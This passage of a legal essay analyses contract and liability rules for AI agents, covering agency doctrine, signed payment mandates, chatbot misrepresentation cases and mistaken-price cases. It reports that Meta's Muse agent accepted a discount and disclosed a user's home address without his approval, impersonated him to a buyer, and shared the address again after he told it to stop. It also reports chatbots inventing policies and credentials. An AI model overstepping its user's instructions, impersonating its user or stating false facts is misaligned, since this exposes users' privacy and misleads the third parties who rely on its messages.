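In most cases the recipient loses little if Mik is right, because someone who sees only one entity can treat the message as coming directly from the company. Whether Mik is right matters more when the AI agent acts outside its job. Suppose the pump agent offers to sell the supplier's warehouse. Under apparent authority, the buyer has to point to something the supplier did that suggested this software could sell real estate. The agent's own assurance that it has full authority does not count, because the appearance must come from the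 principal. The tool view has no such limit, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable buyer could have taken the offer seriously. Both approaches probably lead to the same result for a warehouse, but they might not for something closer to the agent's job, such as a ten-year maintenance contract.

### Consent in advance

Toomey thinks that two language models cannot make a contract by themselves, but still has to account for markets in which algorithms trade all day. Hoffman describes Toomey's solution as a form of incorporation by reference, in which a contract adopts terms found elsewhere. Two people agree to be bound by what a program produces, and the court enforces the agreement between those two people. On this account, the deployer does consent, but in advance and in general terms.

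Hoffman objects that Toomey assumes, but doesn't show, that real cases have this structure. In a paper, Hoffman and Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association describe disputes they expect soon. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad authority, and the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify the supplier for certain losses. On Monday nobody notices, so staff accept the goods and pay the invoices.

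The company authorised the agent but not the clause, and it never agreed with the suppliers to accept whatever the software produced. Its conduct on Monday may still bind it through ratification, a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act. A principal who knowingly takes the benefit of such an act is also bound by its terms. The company will answer that it didn't know about the clause, and ratification ordinarily requires knowledge of the important facts. Hoffman expects that defence to conflict with the rule against wilful blindness, since a company that deliberately never checks has chosen not to know.

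Another dispute is about evidence. Two AI agents start from published terms and modify them as they negotiate. When the deal fails, the parties have the published terms, the modifications, both agents' logs and the platform's configuration, but no settled way to tell which of these make up the contract. It is therefore hard even to identify the output the parties supposedly agreed to accept.

Toomey's account works for businesses that signed a framework agreement before connecting their systems, which is also the case that the first paragraph of Article 7 covers. Extending it to strangers would require something very like apparent authority. The extension would treat a company as consenting to its agent's output by using the agent, and a supplier as accepting this by dealing with the agent. The company would say that it agreed to ordinary purchasing terms and not to an unusual indemnity.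 Suppliers cannot see that limit, so a court would have to ask what the company's conduct led them to believe.

Hoffman's argument is therefore stronger for the disputes courts are likely to see. Hoffman also admits that the doctrines available for those disputes, including apparent authority and ratification, developed around human salesclerks and their supervisors.

### The keyboard in Toronto

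In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports Robb's account of what happened next. Muse agreed to a low price for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned of this late that night.

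According to the commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly, the keyboard was listed at 15 Canadian dollars, and Muse accepted 10. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and told Muse to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He thought this let Muse answer messages without asking each time, but he expected it to consult him before accepting an offer.

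The facts are partly in dispute. David Singleton of the Muse team said Meta had consistently found in similar reports that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse asked him about the sale only after the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorisation it already had. Sataua (2026) later reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Meta had talked to Robb about what went wrong and that he and the buyer had made amends.

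If Muse is seen as a tool, the buyer has an easy case. The acceptance came from Robb's account and was written in the first person, and a third off is an ordinary discount for a used keyboard, so a reasonable buyer would think Robb had agreed to sell for 10 dollars. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide also mostly favor attributing the acceptance to Robb, because he used Muse for the listing and stood to receive the money, although Meta controlled much of how the software operated.

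The messenger comparison fits badly because Robb never wrote an acceptance at 10 dollars for Muse to garble. He wrote only his address, which reached the buyer without an error. He complains that Muse sent it without asking him first.

If Muse is treated like an employee, the first question is what actual authority it had. That depends on what "Allow Always" covered, and FKKS lists such settings and permission toggles as possible sources of actual authority. Permission to answer messages doesn't necessarily include permission to cut the price by a third, though a user who chooses never to be asked again leaves much to the software's discretion. When Robb questioned it, Muse said it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address. This is weak evidence of why Muse shared it, because AI agents compose such explanations afterwards.

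*Apparent* authority does not help this buyer, because he thought he was writing to Robb and so had no belief about an agent's powers. Mik's objection is strongest here, but the buyer doesn't need the doctrine, because Robb let software write in his name and the buyer took the messages at face value. If Muse had introduced itself as an AI assistant, the buyer would have had more reason to wonder whether Robb knew about the price, but he could also have argued apparent authority.

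Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked friends to test it, and that Muse gave the address out again. By then Muse clearly had no actual authority to share it. A stranger who received that message would have been in the same position as the first buyer, because a user's private instruction to an AI agent doesn't change what outsiders see. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher quoted by Sataua, compares using an AI agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", but outsiders can't see that list.

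Treating the messages as Robb's determines what the buyer could believe about the sale, but it doesn't show that Robb agreed to disclose where he lives. Whether he agreed to that is a matter between him and Meta.

### Signed mandates

The buyer in Toronto had to infer Robb's consent from appearances. Payment and technology companies have been developing a more direct method for purchases, in which the person signs a digital statement of what the AI agent may buy. Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 and called these statements mandates.

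Suppose the person buying pumps wants their own AI agent to do the shopping. In the protocol as first published, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The buyer approves an *intent mandate*, for example for up to 100 pumps at no more than 45,000 euros in total, by Friday.
2. The buyer's device signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the device should hold.
3. The AI agent finds a seller, whose system draws up a cart with exact items and prices and signs it.
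4. If the buyer is present, they approve the final cart and sign a *cart mandate*. If not, the agent may go ahead on the strength of the intent mandate, provided that the cart meets its conditions.

Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. If someone changes 45,000 to 54,000 after signing, the check fails. The seller can show that whoever controlled the buyer's key approved this exact text, which makes it hard for the buyer to claim later that the agent acted alone. In agency law terms, the mandate is a statement by the principal about the agent's authority, so the seller no longer has to guess that authority from appearances. But a seller who has seen the limit of 45,000 euros cannot reasonably rely on the agent's promise to pay 50,000.

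The signature does not establish who was holding the device, or whether that person read what they signed. Robb says the permission prompt in Muse was easy to overlook, and a signature on a prompt like that would prove only that he had pressed the button. A signature also does not resolve vague wording. If the mandate is for "quiet pumps", the seller and the buyer may disagree about whether the ones in the cart qualify. Nor does the signature cover anything the agent tells the seller outside the mandate, such as a promise of repeat orders.

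A mandate from the buyer also doesn't show whether the seller meant its price. The seller's signature on the cart shows that its system committed to 40 euros a pump. But if the system signs carts automatically, the signature is another output that no person at the seller has looked at.

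## Relying on facts and policies an AI agent states

A buyer can accept the pump agent's price, but not its answer that the pumps tolerate salt water. If the answer is false, the buyer usually has a claim only if they reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. (The answer may also become a term of the sale, in which case the supplier is in breach if the pumps corrode, however reasonable the buyer was.)

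Statements about policies are harder to classify as either facts or promises. If an agent wrongly says that a pump resists salt water, the supplier cannot make that true, but it can honour a 60-day return period that the agent made up. A buyer who reads "you can return them within 60 days" before ordering could easily take it as a promise. However, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's description of a policy as a statement of fact in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a chatbot's false answer.

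### A refund for a bereavement flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of when the ticket was issued.

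In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the website. That page said that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt paid full fare for a flight out and, a few days later, for a flight home. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the refund.

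Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and resulting loss.

On negligence, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline owed a duty of care because of its business relationship with the customer, and it had already admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading. The tribunal had little evidence because the airline provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision does not indicate how much testing would have been enough.

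Most of the argument was about reliance. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was right. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* similarly asks why a customer would think to fact-check a company's own chatbot.

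The link is the airline's best argument, since it led directly to the contrary rule. But the answer was complete without it, and a reader would take a link on the words "bereavement fares" as a source of more detail rather than a warning that the answer might be wrong. Someone who had opened the page and seen the conflict would have had a much weaker case.

As for loss, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt's enquiries before the trip and persistence afterwards supported this.

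Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The tribunal calculated that two bereavement fares with taxes and charges would have cost $979.48. It subtracted this from the $1,630.36 it thought Moffatt had paid and awarded the difference, $650.88. The two tickets, at $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 short. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

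Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. In Moffatt's case, they came to the same amount as honouring the policy the chatbot stated, because the reduced fare existed and Moffatt could presumably have applied for it in time if the chatbot had given the correct procedure.

The two amounts can differ when the agent invents the benefit itself. If the pump supplier accepts no returns, the buyer would have learned this from a correct answer. A buyer who would have ordered anyway lost nothing because of the false answer, and can return the pumps only if the 60-day period became part of the contract.

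Moffatt is a small-claims ruling and does not bind other courts. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, its standard conditions of carriage, but did not produce them. The decision therefore leaves open whether a suitable term would have protected the airline.

### Later rulings

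Courts and regulators have since supported the view that a business is responsible for what its AI tells people. Their decisions give less guidance on when a customer may rely on those statements, because most arose from other kinds of dispute.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, came closest on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment, had sued a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot wrongly said yes when asked whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and in further answers it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

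The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website texts and similar material, which did not contain the false claim. The court still treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it had enough control over the chatbot.

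The court added that the company should have anticipated both the question and the risk of an invented answer, since patients obviously care about a doctor's qualifications. The court did not need this point to decide the case, but the point helps clarify the element that Moffatt left vague. A careful business would at least test its AI agent on the questions customers are most likely to ask.

The company also argued that consumers check what chatbots tell them and know that chatbots make mistakes. The court found no basis for assuming this of consumers in general. It thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if consumers did not trust its answers.

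The Hamm judgment therefore supports Moffatt on responsibility. It supports Moffatt less directly on reliance, because under German unfair competition law the association only had to show that the answers were likely to influence consumers' decisions, and no patient had to prove reliance or loss. The court left open whether a different rule applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because it could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

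Later that month, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates in response to a query. Two of them had wrongly associated a publishing house with subscription traps and unrelated companies. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, partly because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026).

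Google argued that users could check the links and knew they should. The court answered that a speaker does not usually escape liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it by further research. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front-page headlines. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to investigate.

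That reasoning would help Moffatt with the link. But the publisher sued over what Google had told other people, and had not relied on the summaries itself. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court granted only an interim injunction, and ASIS reports that Google announced an appeal.

American courts had apparently not decided a case similar to Moffatt by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In July a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation claim against Google over its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling neither supports nor limits Moffatt on reliance, because Starbuck, like the publisher, is suing over the chatbot's statements about him.

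A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out something close to the separate-entity argument. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still raise foreseeability and comparative fault, so a business could presumably argue that the customer should have checked.

The CMA, the UK competition and consumer regulator, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. This is the same position on responsibility as in Moffatt. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026).

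Young (2026) argues in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional English rules on misrepresentation are difficult to apply to chatbots because they depend on human intention and agency. The difficulty seems most serious for deceit, which requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In a negligence claim, a court can instead consider how carefully the business set up and tested its agent.

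### What an AI label changes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and only for systems already on the market before August. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

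A provider may omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly, excluding helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may mistake for human ones. Under the guidelines, agents that negotiate or conclude contracts should also disclose whom they are acting for. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

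The Commission says the notice should help people match their trust to the system's reliability. Article 50 does not settle who bears the risk of a wrong answer, even when the person has seen the notice. The guidelines leave the consumer-law ban on misleading statements in place, and the Munich court observed that the AI Act's complaint procedure exists alongside remedies under national law.

The duty to disclose may fall on a different business from the one liable for the agent's answer. If a pump supplier rents an agent that a software company markets under its own name, the software company must build in the notice, but a buyer whose pumps corrode will still seek compensation from the supplier.

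Telling customers that they are talking to an AI does little to change whether they can reasonably rely on its statements of fact or policy. Both sides in Moffatt implicitly agreed that no employee had written the answer, and the tribunal still found the customer's reliance reasonable. A customer can infer from the disclosure that software wrote the answer, but not that the company disclaims responsibility for it.

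Labelling a chatbot as AI matters more when the customer wants to infer that a person made a decision. If the chatbot writes that it has "spoken to the manager", who has agreed to waive a fee, the customer has some reason to wonder whether that conversation took place. The label gives no particular reason for doubt when the chatbot merely states the standard fee.

### Warnings that answers may be wrong

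A warning about accuracy can do more to limit liability, because it concerns whether the customer should rely on the answer at all. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable report on a client's finances "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that the advertising agency that relied on the report had no claim. In 1989, however, the House of Lords refused to let surveyors use a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, because the disclaimer was not reasonable, as legislation required.

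A company whose chatbot misstates its refund policy looks more like the surveyors than the bank. It uses the chatbot to win and keep customers, and it can easily check the policy, whereas the customer has to rely on what the company says.

The Prindle Institute (2026), writing about the Munich case, argues that we remain responsible for what we tell people even if we remind them we might be wrong. Someone seriously worried that a statement is false should retract it or not make it. A deployer can follow this advice by having its agent decline refund questions or quote the official policy word for word.

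The Munich court also reasoned that an AI summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link behind it. A business that invites customers to ask its agent instead of reading the terms has a similar problem if it later blames them for not reading the terms. But the court also mentioned the lack of any warning, so a clear warning might have made some difference.

The weight a warning deserves depends largely on how specific it is. "Answers may be wrong" applies equally to opening hours and refund rules, so the customer can't tell which answer to check. "I can't confirm refund rules, so please check the Bereavement travel page before you book" identifies what to check and where, and the customer sees it before booking. Moffatt would probably have lost if the chatbot had written that. An agent can undermine its own warning by adding "I've checked, and you're definitely covered".

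The recipient's expertise and the amount at stake matter too. An engineer ordering 100 pumps for a harbour should probably ask for the data sheet even without a warning, while a grieving customer booking one flight has less reason to verify a clear answer.

In a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, Italy's competition authority complained that the chat window contained no warning about invented answers, according to AGCOM, the communications regulator. The window did carry the phrase "AI-generated, for reference only", but it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The authority considered the phrase too vague, according to ECC-Net Italia. The terms and conditions gave a fuller explanation, also only in English, according to GALA.

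In April 2026, Italy's competition authority announced that DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI had added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows (AGCM, 2026). It closed the cases without finding an infringement, according to GRC Report's *Italy Presses AI Firms to Put “Hallucination” Risks Front & Center*. The outcome supports putting warnings next to the answers, but it does not determine whether a user who saw one could still bring a claim over a wrong answer.

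The European Commission likewise considers a notice disclosing the use of AI insufficient if it appears only in the terms and conditions. The same reasoning fits warnings about accuracy. A customer who doesn't see a warning in clause 14 before booking won't doubt the chatbot's answer because of it. The warning might still limit the company's liability as a contract term, if the customer agreed to the terms and consumer law permits the exclusion, but it is poor evidence that the customer was careless to believe the chatbot.

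People may stop noticing a warning that appears beside every answer, a problem the Commission's guidelines call "banner blindness". A company could reduce this by showing the warning only when the agent discusses subjects it often gets wrong, such as refunds, but the company would need to know which subjects those are.

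## Offers that are too good to be true

A very low price can itself be a sign to the buyer that the seller has made a mistake. A buyer who knows or has reason to know of the mistake and accepts anyway is "snapping up" the offer, and most legal systems then give the seller some way out of the contract. They disagree about how much the buyer must know and whether the seller must bear the consequences of its own carelessness. Courts developed these rules for sellers who had a correct price in someone's head or in a database, but an AI agent's deployer doesn't always have one.

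### Hare skins by the pound

In Hartog v Colin and Shields, a 1939 English case, London hide merchants were negotiating to sell Argentine hare skins to Hartog, a Belgian furrier. The two sides had priced the skins by the piece in all their talks and letters, and in early November the merchants had asked 10 pence each for winter skins. Later that month they sent a written offer that priced the skins by weight instead, with 10,000 winter skins at 10 pence a pound and two other grades at lower prices.

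About three hare skins weigh a pound, so the price of a winter skin had apparently fallen from 10 pence to roughly 3. On the day the offer arrived, Hartog arranged to resell the winter skins at 11 pence a pound. When the merchants refused to deliver, he sued for damages.

Someone outside the trade might not have noticed anything odd in the offer. Justice Singleton relied on Hartog's knowledge of the earlier dealings, the trade's general practice of selling by the piece, and the market, where winter skins had never come close to 3 pence on the evidence the judge accepted. He found that Hartog must have realised, and did in fact know, that there was a mistake, so there was no contract.

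### Printers at 66 dollars

Digilandmall, a Singapore company, sold computer equipment online, including a Hewlett-Packard colour laser printer for offices, priced at 3,854 Singapore dollars. On 8 January 2003, staff of a related company were practising with a new pricing template, and one of them accidentally uploaded it to a live website. The software copied his dummy figures to three sites, where the printer's description became "55" and its usual retail price became 66 dollars.

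Nobody at the company noticed for five days, until a prospective customer telephoned to ask whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The company refused to deliver any, and six buyers sued. The six were friends, all graduates, who had ordered 1,606 printers between them within a few hours on the last night. They would have paid $105,996 for printers worth about $6.2 million.

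The company's system had automatically sent each buyer a confirmation headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation". In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*, the trial judge, Rajah (2004), held that these messages were acceptances and that the company was responsible for software it had programmed. The company could therefore escape the contracts only by proving that the buyers knew, or should have known, of the mistake.

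The judge had unusually good evidence of what the buyers were thinking. The first buyer, a former banker, heard about the printers in an online chat around 1.20 in the morning. When his friend suggested that someone had posted the wrong price, he replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He ordered 100, and within the hour he had emailed 54 friends and business contacts to say that he did not know if the price was an error, that it might change at any time, and that there was no harm in trying.

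Several of the others had looked up the printer online. A tax accountant who ordered 180 found that it sold for about 3,000 dollars, and a businessman who ordered 760 found a price of about 2,000 US dollars. They said they had only wanted to calculate their profit. The judge, Rajah, answered that nobody can calculate a profit without finding the true price, which would have made the mistake obvious. One of the six, a lawyer, said he had assumed the model was obsolete, but Rajah asked what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

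The fourth buyer had the best case. Before placing one of his orders, he checked the seller's other website and found the same price there. Later that day he telephoned the company to confirm his purchases, but no one called him back. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*, Chao (2005), writing for the Court of Appeal, expressed a slight reservation about the finding that this buyer knew of the mistake, but let it stand. The second website was weak confirmation because he knew the two sites were related. If he had doubts, he could also have waited until morning and asked the company before ordering 136 printers.

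The sixth buyer had been asleep. His brother, the man with 760 printers, woke him and then ordered another 330 on his behalf, so the courts treated him as knowing whatever his brother knew. (Quoine v B2C2, a later Singapore case, raised the harder question of whose knowledge counts when software places the order.)

The size and speed of the orders also counted against the buyers. Chao accepted that haste and a wish for profit don't prove knowledge, but a court may weigh them with the other evidence. Rajah described this case as "predatory pack hunting", but he called bargain hunting "perfectly legitimate" and thought someone buying a printer for their own use might be in a different position.

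### Three tests of what the buyer knew

The two Singapore courts agreed on the result but not on the test. Rajah thought the contracts would be void if the buyers knew of the mistake, or if any reasonable person in their position would have known. Chao accepted only the first ground.

Under Chao's test, the buyer must have actually known that the seller was mistaken. A court can infer this from what the buyer saw, the buyer's experience and what a reasonable person would have realised in the same position. Actual knowledge includes wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, but the buyer must have been aware of a "real reason" to suspect a mistake, and merely failing to think about the price is not enough.

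If the buyer actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the buyer only *should* have known, the contract is valid at common law. A court may still set it aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules that English courts developed alongside the common law, but only if the buyer also behaved improperly. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake can count as improper behavior, but carelessness does not, because in Chao's view the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care.

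Commentators disagree about whether English law is this strict. *Great Debates in Contract Law* takes Hartog to show that either actual or constructive knowledge is enough. Chao reads phrases such as "could not reasonably have supposed" as part of the judge's reasoning for finding that Hartog did know. The case can't settle the point, because a judge who has found actual knowledge doesn't need to decide whether constructive knowledge would be enough. In a 1996 case, Justice Mance spoke of a mistake that the other party "knew or ought reasonably to have known", though he too wanted some real reason to suspect a mistake.

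The American test asks whether the buyer had *reason to know*. Section 153 of the Second Restatement lets a party cancel a contract for its own mistake if it meets these conditions:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which that party made the contract.
- It had a material effect on the exchange, to that party's disadvantage.
- That party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it by its own fault, or else enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

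A person has reason to know something if they have information from which someone of ordinary intelligence would infer it, or would at least see a substantial chance of it. This is slightly narrower than "should know", which can include a duty to find out. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Mistake* blurs the difference by stating the rule as a ban on exploiting a mistake one knows or should know about. The difference could matter to a first-time buyer of pumps who never looked up the normal price. The buyer could easily have discovered the mistake, but may have had no information that pointed to it.

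Under the American test, the contract is voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party cancels it. This protects third parties better than treating the contract as void. Suppose the buyer gets the pumps at 40 euros each and resells them to a harbour authority that doesn't know about the mistake. If the first sale was void, the buyer never owned the pumps, and the supplier may be able to take them back from the harbour authority. If the sale was voidable and the supplier had not yet cancelled it, the harbour authority can normally keep them.

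Under German law, by contrast, the right to cancel does not depend on what the buyer knew. In 2005 the Bundesgerichtshof decided a case (VIII ZR 79/04) about a notebook computer sold online. A shop employee correctly entered the price as 2,650 euros, but software garbled it on the way to the website's database, and the site offered the notebook for 245 euros. A customer ordered one, and the shop's system confirmed the order. The shop delivered the notebook, then cancelled the sale and demanded the computer back.

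The court allowed this. It saw no difference between a seller who mistypes a price and one whose software alters the price on its way to the customer. The mistake occurred in the shop's notebook advertisement, which was only an invitation to make offers, but it still affected the shop's later acceptance of the customer's offer.

The buyer's knowledge affects only the compensation for reliance, which the seller does not owe if the buyer knew of the mistake or negligently missed it. Buyers must take more care here under German law than under either of the other tests, because ordinary carelessness is enough to lose them the compensation.

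The seller must also act without undue delay, though it needn't use the correct legal term. A dispute over ten generators priced at 285 euros in total reached the OLG Düsseldorf, a regional appeal court. The seller had written that it was cancelling because of a "system error". According to the reasoning recorded in the judgment, this was clear enough, since any sensible buyer would have seen that the price was the reason. If a shop has neither accepted the order nor shipped the goods, the German e-commerce association bevh advises it simply to tell the customer that there is no contract yet.

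### The pumps at 40 and at 360 euros

Suppose the supplier's list price is 400 euros per pump, and the AI agent miscopies it as 40 euros in one case and 360 euros in another. In each case, the buyer orders 100 pumps and spends 600 euros on a lorry to collect them. The table shows the likely results if the supplier objects promptly.

| Price quoted and what the buyer knew | Actual knowledge (Singapore) | Reason to know (US) | Cancellation for mistake (Germany) |
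|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros; the buyer knows it is wrong | No contract | Supplier may cancel | Sale at 400 if the buyer saw that 400 was meant; otherwise supplier may cancel and owes nothing |
| 40 euros; the buyer had the facts to see the mistake but honestly missed it | Sale at 40 | Supplier may cancel | Supplier may cancel and owes nothing |
| 40 euros; the buyer had no reason for doubt | Sale at 40 | Sale at 40, unless enforcing it would be unconscionable | Supplier may cancel but pays for the lorry |
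| 360 euros; the buyer had no reason for doubt | Sale at 360 | Sale at 360 | Supplier may cancel but pays for the lorry |

At 40 euros, the dispute will mostly be about which of the first three rows applies. A wholesaler who has paid 400 for years will have trouble persuading a court that he didn't notice the new price. The third row might apply to a buyer who has never bought a pump, although ordering 100 suggests that the buyer knows the market.

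How improbable a price must be before a buyer should ask about it depends on the goods and the trade. At 360 euros, hardly any buyer would suspect a mistake, because suppliers often give 10 per cent off a large order. Only German law might then release the supplier from the contract, and the supplier would have to show that it would not have sold at 360 euros had it known of the mistake. That would be hard for a supplier that regularly gives such discounts.

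The outcome under German law also depends on how the agent went wrong. In the notebook case, an employee had set the right price and software changed it. If the pump agent itself decides to offer 10 per cent off, it states the price it chose, and the error is in the choice. German courts generally don't allow a party to cancel a contract over an error in working out the price if the other side could not see how it was worked out. A supplier that let its agent choose prices may therefore be bound by a contract at 360 euros, and it is uncertain whether it could cancel one at 40 euros.

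American law could create a different problem for such a supplier. Under section 154 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party bears the risk of a mistake if it knew it had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treated that knowledge as sufficient. A buyer could argue that this describes any supplier who knows that its AI agent sometimes invents prices and lets it quote them unchecked. That argument is plausible from a buyer who suspected nothing, but a court would probably resist it from one who knew that 40 was wrong, because that buyer would be profiting from a known error.

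If the buyer realised that 400 was the intended price, the supplier might also want to insist on a sale at 400 instead of just cancelling. German law can allow this by interpretation, as in the case where both parties called whalemeat shark meat. The common law is less clear. Adam and Swan (2005), in *Snapping at an Offer*, discussed such offers on a mailing list for legal scholars. Adam argued that a buyer's "yes" can only reasonably mean acceptance of the offer that the seller evidently intended. But he found few authorities, and those applied the stricter test for correcting a written document. Rajah also mentions that courts can occasionally find a contract on the mistaken party's terms.

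This works only if the buyer could tell what the right price was. Someone who orders a printer at 66 dollars may be sure the price is wrong without knowing what the seller meant to charge. Digilandmall normally charged 3,854 dollars, but a related company charged 3,448 for the same model on its own website.

### How wide the rule should be

One argument for a narrow rule is that buyers need certainty. If sellers could easily undo a sale by pointing to a mistake, buyers could not safely resell the goods or plan around them. Rajah wanted the exception kept small for this reason, though his own test was wider than the one the Court of Appeal adopted.

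Real bargains also exist. The printer buyers pointed out that sellers may slash prices because a model is obsolete or they need to clear stock. That argument is generally sound, though it failed for these buyers because they expected to resell the printers at a large profit. Much of business consists of knowing the value of something better than the other side does, and a buyer who has to share that knowledge before every purchase has little reason to acquire it. In a 1975 English case about a lease, Lord Justice Russell accepted that some "high-minded men" would give up a lucky bargain once they learned of the other side's miscalculation, but he did not think courts should require everyone else to do the same.

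A wide rule can also let a seller back out of a sale it merely regrets. If the market price of pumps rises after the sale, a supplier has a motive to falsely claim that a system error produced the quote. The printer buyers eventually accepted that the company's mistake was genuine, and the company could trace it to one upload on one afternoon. When an AI agent gives different answers to the same question, a supplier may find it much harder to prove that a low quote was a mistake, and a buyer may find it just as hard to disprove it.

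The main argument for a wide rule is that the law should not reward opportunism. Holding the seller to 40 euros gives the buyer a windfall at the expense of someone who made a mistake, and the buyer could usually have prevented this by asking. Digilandmall learned of its mistake because one customer asked, and it immediately began removing the printer from its websites.

A test of actual knowledge is also hard to apply to hundreds of buyers at once. The six friends left chat messages and emails, but most people who click on a wrong price leave no record of what they thought. Rajah suggested that when a mistake draws many buyers, a court could assume that each buyer knew of it, at least where a quick search on the same screen would have revealed the true price, and require the buyer to prove otherwise.

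His suggestion would also address the incentive Chao's test gives buyers not to look up the normal price. Looking it up gives a buyer knowledge that can defeat the claim, while a buyer who doesn't check may keep the bargain. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers buyers who avoid checking because they suspect what they will find, but not those who never think to check.

A flexible rule would not obviously be less predictable, either. *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (Yeo, 2004), a comment on the trial judgment, called the fear that flexible equitable principles would bring uncertainty and litigation "arguably exaggerated". Chao agreed, adding that it is no harder to decide what is equitable than what is reasonable.

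How wide the test can sensibly be depends heavily on the remedy. Chao had good reason to require actual knowledge where the contract would be void, because voidness can take goods away from innocent third parties. A right to cancel even against honest buyers is easier to defend when, as in Germany, the supplier has to pay for the lorry. The buyer then loses the windfall but is no worse off than if the agent had quoted 400 euros.

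## Whose knowledge counts when software accepts an offer

If the buyer of the pumps also uses an AI agent, the two agents can agree on 40 euros overnight. The three knowledge tests for mistaken offers all depend on what the buyer knew or had reason to know, but no person on the buyer's side has seen the price. The leading judgment on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned older and simpler trading software.

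### Ether at 250 times the market price

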